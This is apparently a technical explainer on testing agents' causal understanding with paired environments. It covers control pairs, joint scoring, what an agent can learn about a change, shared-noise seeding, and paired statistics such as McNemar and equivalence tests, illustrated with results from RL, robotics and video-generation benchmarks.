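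In richer environments, it may be impossible to work out by hand what each kind of agent would do. The tester can then train stand-in agents known to follow the rival rules and record their behaviour in both environments. Déletang and colleagues did this for two rooms that each held a red and a green pill, with only one room open at a time. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones. When an unknown agent took a red pill, their model put the probability that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room at 0.992. They point out that this prediction depends on the choice of stand-ins, because it assumes that the unknown agent belongs to a population resembling the agents they trained.

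### Scoring actions as well as outcomes

Some pairs of environments can't distinguish two agents by reward. In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key in the room opens it. Agent A trained with the door open in some episodes and closed in others, while Agent B trained only with the door closed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
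| Takes the key, door closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Takes the key, door open | 0.513 | 0.996 |
| Gets the reward, door closed | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Gets the reward, door open | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Both agents nearly always get the reward, but only A's decision to take the key depends on whether the door is closed. B fetches the key even when it doesn't need it. A tester who recorded only rewards would have missed this difference and found B slightly better. Penalizing agents for taking an unneeded key would make the difference show up in the reward too. The paper describes A as taking the key only when the door is closed, which doesn't fit the 0.513 in its own results. Perhaps A sometimes walked over the key on its way to the door.

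A change in the agent's actions does not by itself show causal understanding either. In the switch example, an agent that read the sign backwards would change its route as often as the reference policy. It would take the long route in the base room, earning 0.6, and use the dead switch in the altered room, earning 0. The tester should therefore predict the direction of the change and check it against the regret.

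### Requiring success in both environments

Every policy that ignores the sign scores 50 percent if the tester averages correct route choices over the two rooms. If the tester instead counts a success only when the agent chooses correctly in both rooms, always using the switch and always taking the long route both score zero. Choosing at random scores 25 percent under this rule if the choices in the two rooms are independent.

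Gardner and colleagues give a model credit for a set of related examples only if it answers every one correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) illustrates why with two questions about plants: whether Marsilea or Brabejum has more species, and which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" would get the first right, but it would have no sound basis for answering both.

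Joint scores depend on ordinary accuracy, so the same paper proposes comparing them with the range that a given accuracy allows. A model that is right 90 percent of the time must get between 80 and 90 percent of pairs entirely right, depending on whether its errors fall in different pairs or in the same ones. At 60 percent accuracy, the range is 20 to 60 percent. A joint score of 80 percent is therefore the lowest possible for the more accurate model, but a tester who compared only joint scores would not realise this.

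### Four patterns of response

Low regret in both rooms does not establish that an agent has causal understanding. For example, an agent trained only in the base room might respond to any unfamiliar sign by taking the long route. It would earn 1.0 in the base room and 0.6 in the altered one, with no regret in either.

A control pair can expose this agent. The tester could leave the switch working and put up a sign that reads "lamp disconnected". The reference policy still uses the switch, whereas the wary agent takes the long route and loses 0.4. (An agent that had memorised the right route for each sign would pass this test too.)

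An agent may or may not respond to each of the two kinds of pair, which gives four possible patterns. A response here means a change in what the agent does, whether or not its reward changes.

| Relevant change | Irrelevant change | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Responds | Does not respond | The agent's choices depend on the declared dependency, or on something that indicates it, provided that they change in the right direction |
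| Responds | Responds | The agent reacts to changes in general, or the edits disrupted it |
| Does not respond | Does not respond | The agent follows a fixed routine |
| Does not respond | Responds | The agent relies on a shortcut |

Agent A in the grass-and-sand maze shows the last pattern, since it followed the floor and ignored the pill.

A robot controller can appear to understand instructions when it is only following a fixed routine. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models on variations of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and found that they coped well with reworded instructions because they were barely using the instructions. The experimenters then changed the target in both the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, leaving everything else alone. Success fell from high levels to almost nothing, and in nearly all attempts the robot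 carried out its original task on the original object.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports that models with success rates above 90 percent on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when the experimenters moved the objects or changed the task. The paper attributes their apparent stability under other changes largely to overfitting.

Averaging scores over relevant and irrelevant changes can hide an agent's failure to respond to the relevant ones. *LIBERO-PRO* varies the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the table. A robot that replayed one memorised movement per scene could in principle score 100 percent when the objects' look, the wording or the table changed, and zero when the positions or the task changed, for an average of 60 percent. *RageVLA* (2026) describes this problem in recent models, which keep high totals while scoring close to zero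 once objects move or the task changes. *RageVLA*'s own controller receives the objects' positions as an input. Changing those inputs changed its behaviour even in the original layouts, so its movements depend on them.

Testing each change separately can also show which input a routine depends on. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses one condition that moves the objects and another that changes the instruction but keeps the scene. A controller that recalls its movement from the instruction should reach for the object's old location when the objects move. One that recalls it from the scene should continue the old task when the instruction changes.

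Testing only with irrelevant changes is no better. Resani and Shi use a "context twin", which keeps the physical state and the action but changes something like a pattern drawn into the image, so the action's predicted effect should stay the same. On three sets of simulated robot tasks, their training method cut the sensitivity of predicted effects to such changes by 66 percent and reduced prediction errors by about 20 percent when the physics changed. The first figure has to be read with the second, because a model that always predicted no effect would be perfectly insensitive to context.

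### Joint scoring in What-If World

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models that generate video, scoring pairs jointly. It tests prediction rather than action, since the models take no actions and earn no reward. Each of its 319 items has a starting image and two prompts that describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. The prompts leave out the consequence, which the model must supply. The scenes come from recordings of driving and of robot arms.

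The rubric has four parts, and for a pair of videos they require the following:

- **Adherence:** the two videos show visibly different actions, as the prompts specify.
- **Physics:** the motion matches before the change and then diverges in a physically plausible way.
- **Environment:** the backgrounds are nearly identical.
- **Outcome:** the videos end in different states, and the difference goes in the predicted direction.

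The researchers also applied versions of the first three checks to each video separately. None of the nine models they tested scored above 52 percent on the paired measure. The table gives the results for the top three and for HunyuanVideo-1.5, one of the four open-source models.

| Model | Separate average | Paired average | Adherence (paired) | Physics (paired) | Environment (paired) | Outcome |
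|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 42.6% | 69.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 70.5% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 32.0% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 20.4% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 10.7% |

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average score of the nine models on videos judged separately but came third on pairs. HunyuanVideo's physics looked plausible in 64.4 percent of single videos but passed the paired check in only 12.2 percent of cases.

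The paired score is the average of the four pass rates, so it is more lenient than requiring a pair to pass all four checks. Two identical videos would pass the environment check and fail the rest, for a score of 25 percent. HunyuanVideo got this score on one group of overtaking scenes, where it always passed the environment check and never passed the other three. The open-source models' average of 27.8 percent is only 2.8 points above what identical videos would score. The share of pairs that pass all four checks cannot exceed the lowest of the four rates, so for Grok Imagine it is at most 42.6 percent.

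Cai and colleagues stress that models produce pairs of individually convincing videos that fail to differ as they should, but their results support this less strongly than the headline gap suggests. The nine models produced 2,871 pairs of videos across 319 items, and both videos passed every separate check in only 314 pairs. The outcome was wrong in about 26 of those 314 pairs (8.3 percent), and watching the videos one at a time would not reveal these failures. In most of the other failed pairs, at least one video was faulty by itself.

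The judge was another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 421 samples labelled by people, it agreed with the human labels on 82.3 percent of decisions, close to the 84.0 percent agreement between people. With this much disagreement, the 0.8-point gap between the top two models probably means little. Each prompt also produced only one video, so some differences within a pair may be due to chance. Generating two videos from the same prompt would provide a control pair and show how large chance differences are.

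In 59.4 percent of outcome failures, both videos ended in the same state. For example, one model generated snow on a road but gave the car the same braking distance as on dry tarmac. In 9.8 percent, the difference between the videos was the opposite of what it should have been, as when a car that was supposed to brake ended up closer to the taxi in front.

A model might fail because it can't work out what should happen or because it can't depict the outcome. To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues added the expected outcome to the prompts for Grok Imagine. The outcome pass rate rose from 45.1 to 52.0 percent, a much smaller gain than we would expect if working out the outcome were the main difficulty. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of scenes, but it suggests that much of the failure comes from difficulty depicting the change.

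## Deciding what the agent may learn about the change

In the two switch rooms, a sign gave the agent all the information it needed to choose a route. If the tester removes the sign, the rooms and rewards stay the same, but the test measures a different ability. The tester therefore has to decide what the agent can find out about the change, and when.

The table shows what the best policy would earn under each of five possibilities. In the first row, the two rooms are assumed to be equally likely. In the third row, the agent has enough time to try the switch and then take the long route, but arriving late cuts the reward from 0.6 to 0.5.

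| What the agent can find out | Reward, base | Reward, altered | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | Choose the route that is better on average |
| What the sign says | 1.0 | 0.6 | Read the sign and work out what follows |
| Whether the door opens, during the episode | 1.0 | 0.5 | Notice the failure and change course |
| Whatever it discovers on a free visit beforehand | 1.0 | 0.6 | Try the switch and remember the result |
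| The rewards of many more training episodes | 1.0 | 0.6, eventually | Learn a new habit |

### No information

An agent cannot respond to a difference that doesn't affect its observations. If two environments give any agent the same observations with the same probabilities, it makes the same choices with the same probabilities in both, even if it understands cause and effect perfectly.

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, gives an example with three on/off variables, which can be pictured as lights. Light 1 turns on light 2 one step later. In the chain model, light 2 turns on light 3 after another step. In the fork model, light 1 turns on light 3 directly, two steps later. Lights can also come on at random, but if light 2 never does, it always matches light 1's state one step earlier, and the two models produce identical sequences. To tell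 them apart, something has to turn on light 2 independently of light 1. Light 3 then follows in the chain but not in the fork.

Lansdell rewarded a neural network for naming the correct model after ten observations. The network could not learn to do this from the lights alone. It learned within a few thousand trials if outside events also switched lights on and it saw which ones, or if it chose which lights to switch on. In a version that showed the lights as blurred pixels, it learned without seeing which lights the outside events had affected, but needed about 50,000 trials. The same kind of network succeeded whenever the necessary information was available, so it failed with the lights alone because it lacked that information.

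An agent in the switch rooms is in the same position when there is no sign. Let q be the share of episodes that take place in the base room. Always using the switch earns q on average and the long route earns 0.6, so the switch is the better choice when q is above 0.6. An agent trained only in the base room is therefore right to use the switch, and earning nothing in the altered room is not evidence that it misunderstands switches. The failure does show that the agent's reward depends on the link, which matters if the link might break in use. Success in the altered room shows even less, since an agent can succeed there by always taking the long route.

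The usual reference policy is an unfair standard here because it uses information about which room the agent is in. It averages 0.8 over the two rooms, while the best policy without that information averages 0.6, so only an average below 0.6 counts against the agent.

### A visible or stated cue

A readable cue makes the reference policy a fair standard again, because it and the agent can act on the same information from the first step. The theorem about robust agents also assumes that the agent receives notice of each change. An agent that fails may have missed the cue, or read it without working out what follows. Success may mean that the agent worked out the consequences or that it memorised the right action for each cue.

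In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) built an early test that separates these explanations. Each episode had a different causal graph of five numerical variables, one of them always hidden. Each possible link had a weight of −1, 0 or 1. The agent had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. Finally, the agent picked a visible variable and received its value as a reward.

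Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one choice in four is the variable at −5 and the others average zero. An agent that reads the cue and only avoids that variable earns 0 on average. To earn more, it has to work out which variables the change pushes up. Memory alone would not help, because the researchers froze the trained networks and tested them on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training in any ordering of the variables.

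Some agents spent the four steps setting variables to 5 and watching the effects. Others could only choose a variable and see a sample in which it happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared this second group, the conditioning agents, with a baseline calculated from the exact correlations, which treats the forced value as if it had arisen naturally. As in the corridor with the two agents, a forced value is no evidence about its causes, so the baseline gives wrong estimates of them and of anything else they influence.

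The conditioning agents earned more than the baseline (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵), but only when the forced variable had a cause in the graph, which is where the two ways of reasoning disagree. The agents that could intervene did only marginally better than the conditioning agents overall (p = 0.06). But they did clearly better (p = 10⁻⁵) when the forced variable shared a hidden cause with another variable, which observation alone generally cannot resolve.

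The paper presents the conditioning result as causal reasoning from observational data, but the agents had unusually good data. Their samples used the value 5, which the researchers chose because it lies outside the variables' normal range, so someone observing these graphs would hardly ever collect such samples. Agents that saw ordinary samples did worse.

### Feedback during the episode

A tester who intends to give no information can give some by accident. If the agent sees that the door has stayed shut and still has time to act, it has received feedback, and a good agent should try something else. A fair test compares the agent with a solver that starts equally ignorant and also has to spend time discovering the change. In the altered switch room, that solver earns 0.5, not 0.6.

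The timing of the change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, distinguishes changes fixed before an episode starts from changes made while the robot is acting. If the switch never works during the episode, everything the agent sees is good evidence about it, but if it stops working halfway through, the agent also has to discard what it learned earlier in the episode.

*MAP* (2026) tests agents by moving the object they need at a random step. It records the success rate, how often the agent goes to at least one other location after the move, and how many steps pass before the episode ends. An agent that wandered all the time would score well on the second measure without noticing the move, so the tester should take the same measurement in undisturbed episodes. The procedure is meant to test causal understanding, but moving an object changes only a value, the object's location,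 so success mostly shows that the agent can correct a belief about where something is.

With feedback, experimenters can also measure how much an agent's earlier knowledge helps. The lever-and-door experiment in *Grounding Before Generalizing* does this. Each puzzle has seven levers. In each attempt the agent moves two levers and tries the door, and it has 30 attempts to find three sequences that work. In some puzzles, one lever unlocks several others, any of which completes a solution. In the rest, any of several levers unlocks the same second lever. The levers' positions and colours change from puzzle to puzzle.

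The table shows the average number of attempts four language models needed with and without the written solutions to an earlier puzzle, along with published results for people.

| | Without earlier puzzle | With earlier puzzle | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | no |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | yes |
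| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | no |

People found even the first solution faster, in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. No model found the first solution significantly faster, but Gemini found its second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, and DeepSeek in 5.6 instead of 7.5. The paper concludes that people carry an abstract structure into a new puzzle, whereas models have to orient themselves in the puzzle before they can use the structure, and calls this a fundamental limitation.

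That seems too strong, because the structure does not reveal which lever plays which part in the new puzzle. Even a perfect reasoner might gain little from it before finding one sequence that works. After that, it would know which lever to keep and which to replace. Gemini's 1.1 attempts are close to the minimum of one, about what we would expect from such a reasoner. The people also seem to have played the earlier puzzles themselves, and practice may have helped them in ways that reading a solution does not. A solver given the same written solutions would show how large a gain was possible at each stage.

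### Free exploration before a scored test

If the agent can explore before the test, the score depends on whether it looks for the right evidence, interprets it correctly and remembers it. The scored part has to be too short for trial and error, or the agent could succeed without using what it found earlier. Lansdell built an escape room in which one of three buttons opens the door. For 20 steps the agent watches an object bounce between the buttons, sometimes opening the door. It then has 10 steps to press the right button and get out, too few to try each one. After about 200,000 training trials, it usually succeeded.

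In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to explore by imitation alone. An expert program first set each of five variables, A to E, to see what it affected. The program then received a target variable and made the intervention that would raise the target most. The agent trained only on recordings of the expert in which D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent had to run its own experiments in new causal graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, and then raise E.

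The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules can also do well on this task, so the researchers compared its choices with four of them:

- repeat the action that gave the target its highest value
- repeat the action that changed the target most, reversing its sign if the change was downward
- choose the variable most correlated with the target
- do the same after controlling for the other variables

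Across five training runs, the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. The comparison with the two correlation rules is better evidence of causal learning than the comparison with the largest-change rule, because the largest-change rule already uses the results of the agent's own interventions. An agent that followed it would also be responding to causes, but more crudely.

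In a further experiment with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on those five even when that combination of variables had never appeared in training.

When an agent fails after exploring, it may have gathered poor evidence or drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, separated these two explanations by pairing each person who experimented on a machine with another who only watched the same tests. When the machine needed two objects together, 69 percent of the experimenters identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of the watchers. People evidently learn more from tests they choose themselves, even when the evidence is the same. Comparing an agent that explored with one that only read the log of its tests would therefore be unfair, but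 two agents that read the same log can be compared on reasoning alone.

When six language models chose their own tests on this machine, their results varied widely. GPT-5 got both the objects and the rule right in 22 of 24 trials, while the weakest model did so in one. People got both right in 34 of 51.

### Detecting a changed rule in AutumnBench

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build a general procedure called WorldTest around free exploration. The agent explores an environment without rewards, then takes a scored test with a stated objective in a version of that environment. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tasks (129 in total): predicting a hidden part of a scene, planning a route to a target state and detecting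 a change in the rules.

Change detection is the closest to a paired test. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns that one rule will change partway through the test and that it will have to say when.
2. It explores the original world for as long as it likes and can reset it at any time.
3. It chooses to begin the test, which starts under the original rules.
4. A hidden condition, defined by the state of the world and the agent's action, triggers the new rule.
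5. When the agent thinks it has seen the change, it selects "I found the change!", looks back through the frames and submits the one where the change first appeared.

The benchmark defines the time of the change, t\*, as the first step at which the observations become impossible under the original rules. This avoids blaming the agent for missing a difference it could not yet see. It also means that a new rule that only made some event more common would not count as a change.

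Submitting the frame at t\* or the one before it earns 1, and submitting any earlier frame earns 0. A later frame t earns

1.377 / (1 − (t/t\*)e^(−t/t\*)) − 1.178.

The score falls slowly as the submitted frame gets later. A frame at twice the correct time scores 0.71, and an extremely late one still scores about 0.2. An agent acting at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80 percent of the time on average, so if it always submitted the last frame, it would score at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent without understanding anything. Warrier and colleagues do not report this baseline, but the models' scores should be compared with it.

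| Model | Overall | Change detection | Hidden-scene prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, improved greatly on prediction and planning but not on change detection, where the best scores are only a little above what late guessing could achieve. On planning, random play reached the target within 1,000 steps in 39.9 percent of cases, more often than any model except Opus 4.6, although the models probably took far fewer steps.

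The overall human score of 90.2 percent, from 517 people, does not describe a typical person. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores because some participants had made little effort. On a task scored 0 or 1, five successes out of 20 are therefore enough for full marks. Each model had one attempt, so giving the models 20 attempts and scoring them the same way would be a fairer comparison.

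Part of the gap is also unrelated to learning the rules. Warrier and colleagues ran a program that had the true rules of every world, and it too scored well below the human figure on all three tasks. In change detection it acted at random, so it could not seek out the condition that triggered the change.

The models explored less thoroughly than people did. People triggered 92.5 percent of a world's rules at least once before the test, while the five models in the main experiment averaged between 69 and 83 percent. In four of the five, higher coverage went with significantly higher scores. People also often reset the world and repeated their actions with a small change, as an experimenter would, but Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. A tester running a pair can also check coverage, because an agent that never used the switch while exploring cannot be expected to notice later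 that it has stopped working.

### Memory, updating and planning

An agent that detects that a switch does nothing may still fail to take the long route. *MapShift* (Sinha, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to separate three abilities that a single score can mix together: remembering the explored environment, updating beliefs after it changes, and planning with the updated beliefs. The agent first explores without a task reward. The benchmark then changes distances, the connections between places, the dynamics or what things mean, and tests the agent on inference, adaptation and planning.

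Testing in the unchanged environment misses most of the benefit of updating. Sinha measures a benefit of 0.102 there, 0.304 after a change in connections, and 0.724 after a change in meaning. These figures come from a deterministic diagnostic of the benchmark, so they show what the test can detect, not how trained agents perform.

The switch rooms can separate memory, updating and planning in a similar way. To test memory, the tester can return the agent to the unchanged room after a free visit. To test updating, the tester can let the agent try the dead switch and then ask it to predict what pressing the switch again will do. To test planning, the tester can tell the agent that the switch is dead and see whether it takes the long route.

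### Retraining

If the agent continues to train in the altered environment, success after enough episodes is weak evidence of causal understanding. An agent that always used the switch would stop once the switch no longer brought reward, even if it had learned only which actions are rewarded. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that has stopped experimenting may never try the long route and discover that it brings reward.

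The agent's recovery speed is more informative. The fair comparison is with a new agent of the same design, trained from scratch in the altered environment for the same number of episodes. Unequal practice time has complicated comparisons between people and agents in Atari games. If the experienced agent learns faster, something from its earlier training has carried over, but that could be a general skill such as walking. Testing a third agent, trained beforehand in a room with the same layout but no switch, would show how much of the advantage comes from such skills.

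*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the success of three standard learning algorithms, episode by episode, when one part of a small grid-world task changes. In one condition, stationary obstacles begin to move. In another, the world stays the same but the agent's view of it shifts by one cell. Success could dip and recover in the same way in both conditions, although only the first requires the agent to learn anything new about how the world works.

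If a sign distinguishes the switch rooms, the tester can also return the retrained agent to the base room. An agent that has replaced one habit with another will take the long route there too and lose 0.4.

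## Running the pair and analysing the results

An agent's result in a single episode depends partly on random factors, including where objects start, noise, and which actions the agent samples. If both environments use the same random draws, much of this variation cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Otherwise, the tester has to average it out over many episodes.

### Shared seeds and saved states

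To share luck, the tester has to be able to reproduce the whole interaction, including the agent's choices. Déletang and colleagues do this by writing the agent and the environment as deterministic functions of one random seed, ω. With w for the state of the world, o for the observation, m for the agent's memory and a for its action, each step is:

- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
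- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

For a given ω, the episode can unfold in only one way. In a paired test, the tester keeps ω fixed and edits only the part of W that contains the declared dependency.

The same equations let a simulator rewind an episode to any step and continue it differently. The two branches are identical up to that step, so branching suits changes made partway through an episode. The saved state has to be complete, however. Interphyre, the physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, saves positions, velocities and timers that record how long objects have been touching, because many of its levels require contact to last for a certain time. Restoring the positions without the timers would give two branches that look the same but behave differently. For a trained agent, the saved state also has to include its memory.

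The tester must also choose where to branch. Step 40 may come before a collision in one episode and after it in another, so Interphyre lets the tester specify a physical event, such as two objects touching, and branches whenever it happens.

### Keeping the noise aligned

Keeping the random numbers matched across the two environments gets harder once the trajectories diverge. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) observes that paired disease simulations quickly lose their covariance after the first difference between them, because their random numbers fall out of step. Giving each mechanism its own stream of random numbers solves only part of the problem, because the agent may use the same mechanism a different number of times in each environment. Suppose each step on a slippery floor uses one draw to decide whether the agent stumbles,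 and the agent takes three more steps in the altered room before reaching a corridor. Its stumbling draws are then three places ahead of those in the original environment for the rest of the episode.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) proposes computing each random draw from a label for the event it belongs to. A label such as "episode 17, floor, step 12" always produces the same number, however many draws came before it. The tester still has to decide which events correspond, for example whether to match stumbles by step or by floor tile. No label should occur twice in an episode, because the second use would repeat the first draw.

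### The paired difference and its variance

Let Y be the agent's result in the base environment and Y′ its result in the altered one. For each matched episode, the paired difference is D = Y − Y′. Over n independent episodes, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y) + Var(Y′) − 2 Cov(Y, Y′)] / n.

The covariance term is zero without pairing, so pairing helps when the covariance is positive, that is, when episodes that go well in one environment tend to go well in the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy, reports that such correlation is common in simulators with learning agents.

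Using the same coin tosses in both environments doesn't always reduce the variance of D, the difference between the agent's results in the two environments. Suppose an agent always turns left in the grass-and-sand maze, and the tester compares R ← C with R ← 1 − C using the same coin tosses. The agent then finds the pill in one environment exactly when it misses it in the other. D is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1, twice what separate coin tosses would give.

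### What shared noise gains

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured the gain while training language models to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. To find out whether a decision had helped, they replaced it with an alternative, let the model continue from that point and compared the two outcomes. The arithmetic is the same as in a paired-environment test, although their "twin worlds" differ in one of the agent's decisions and paired environments differ in a mechanism.

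A language model produces text by sampling one fragment at a time. Surio and colleagues sampled each fragment by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A twin with the same random numbers picks the same fragment whenever its scores are close enough to the original's. They labelled the random numbers by turn, line and position in the line, so a longer search query in one turn did not change the numbers used in the next.

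Sharing noise multiplies the variance of D by 1 − ρ, where ρ is 2 Cov(Y, Y′) divided by the variance of D under independent noise. If the two outcomes have equal variance, ρ is their ordinary correlation. The table compares three ways of assigning noise in a model with 3 billion parameters. A wrong sign means the comparison favoured the worse choice, as judged by 128 reruns for each decision. Decisions that hardly mattered are excluded.

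| Noise after the changed decision | ρ | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 20.4% |
| Same seed for the whole episode | 0.29 | 14.8% |
| Labelled by turn, line and position | 0.57 | 6.9% |

Part of the improvement comes from a higher rate of ties. With shared, labelled noise, 71 percent of the pairs used in training tied, 7 percent pointed the wrong way and 22 percent pointed the right way. For a rival method with independent noise, the figures were 48, 22 and 30 percent. Shared noise therefore gave fewer decisive comparisons, but about 76 percent of them were right, against 58 percent with independent noise.

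The benefit also shrinks as the effect grows. ρ was 0.72 for decisions that made almost no difference and 0.21 for those that mattered most. Shared noise should therefore help more in a control pair than in a pair whose altered link is essential to the task. It also helps less when the agent's tools are unpredictable. When the researchers randomly replaced 30 percent of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36. Poor alignment makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

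### Two hundred matched episodes

In a constructed example, a tester runs one trained agent through 200 matched episodes, the number that CausalWorld's evaluation protocols use.

| | Succeeds in altered | Fails in altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in base | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Fails in base | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The success rates are 170/200 = 0.85 and 130/200 = 0.65, so the average difference is 0.20. D = 1 in 50 episodes, D = −1 in 10 and D = 0 in the other 140. The variance of D is 60/200 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the standard error of the average is √(0.26/200), or about 0.036.

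If the same success rates had come from unmatched episodes, the variance would be 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.355, and the standard error would be about 0.042. The tester would need 273 episodes in each environment to get the same precision as 200 pairs.

McNemar's test checks whether a difference this large could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 60 discordant episodes, in which the agent succeeded in one environment and failed in the other. As *Instability Floors* (2026) explains, if the change had no effect on the chance of success, each discordant episode would be equally likely to favour either environment, like a coin toss. With b episodes favouring the base environment and c favouring the altered one, the statistic in the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses is

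(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 10)² / 60 ≈ 26.7.

Chance alone would produce a value this high less than once in a million tests.

This formula is an approximation and becomes unreliable when there are few discordant episodes. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares robot controllers from matched starting conditions, calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly when there are fewer than 25 discordant episodes. *NeutronGym* (2026) reports the discordant counts as well as the p-value, so readers can see how few episodes a result may rest on. The counts also help with diagnosis. Here, the tester could replay the ten episodes in which the agent succeeded only in the altered environment and see what it did differently.

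When rewards aren't simply success or failure, the tester can use the average of D and its standard error directly. The same method gives an interval for regret, which the tester still needs in order to judge whether the agent adapted.

### Many episodes, few training runs

The 200 episodes show that one agent's success rate falls by about 0.20 when the dependency changes, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.27. This doesn't show that the training method usually produces such agents, because another run would start from different random weights and gather different experience, and the resulting agent might follow a different rule.

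Suppose the tester trains five agents and runs each through 200 matched episodes. The differences are 0.41, 0.35, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.02. The mean is still 0.20, but the standard deviation between agents is 0.18, so the standard error of the mean is 0.18/√5, or about 0.081. With five agents, the 95 percent t-interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about −0.03 to 0.43. The method's agents might lose nothing on average, or about twice the observed mean.

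Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 0.17 to 0.23, which is seven times too narrow. Running more episodes would hardly narrow the correct interval, because chance variation between episodes accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance between runs. Even unlimited episodes would leave an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.42. About 15 training runs with the same spread would narrow it to 0.10 on either side of the mean.

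The tester should also report each run separately, because the mean matches only one of these five agents. Two lost almost nothing, and two lost nearly twice the mean. A method that sometimes produces agents that rely on a shortcut calls for a different response from one that makes every agent slightly worse.

### When the difference is not significant

In a control pair, the tester hopes to find that behaviour stayed the same. A non-significant result does not show this, because a test with too few episodes can miss even a large change. The table compares two hypothetical tests with the same average difference.

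| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 40 | 400 |
| Success only in base | 4 | 40 |
| Success only in control | 2 | 20 |
| Average difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 90% interval | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The small test shows no statistically significant difference, but a drop of 0.15 remains plausible. The large test shows a small but statistically significant difference.

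A more useful approach is an equivalence test, in which the tester first chooses a margin, δ, below which a difference would not matter. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The tester runs one test to rule out a difference of δ or more and another to rule out a difference of −δ or less. Both succeed at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. With δ = 0.10, the large test establishes equivalence and the small one does not. *Multiple testing* (2026) points out that a difference cannot be both above δ and below −δ, so using two tests requires no extra correction.

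*The Organization of Inference* (2026) used an equivalence margin of 0.10 in success probability on 40 paired tasks. One estimated difference was −0.10, exactly on the edge of the margin, so the test gave a p-value of 0.50 and was inconclusive.

If the claim is about a training method, the equivalence test needs one difference between the paired environments for each training run, because many episodes from one agent cannot show that agents trained with the method generally ignore an irrelevant change.

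Choosing the margin is a matter of judgment. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does a similar calculation but warns that a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects and does not show that smaller ones are negligible. The smallest margin that one of its comparisons supports is 0.427 standard deviations, and it treats that comparison as inconclusive. The warning seems right, since almost any two results are equivalent within some margin. A tester who has already set a pass mark for regret could use that figure as the margin.

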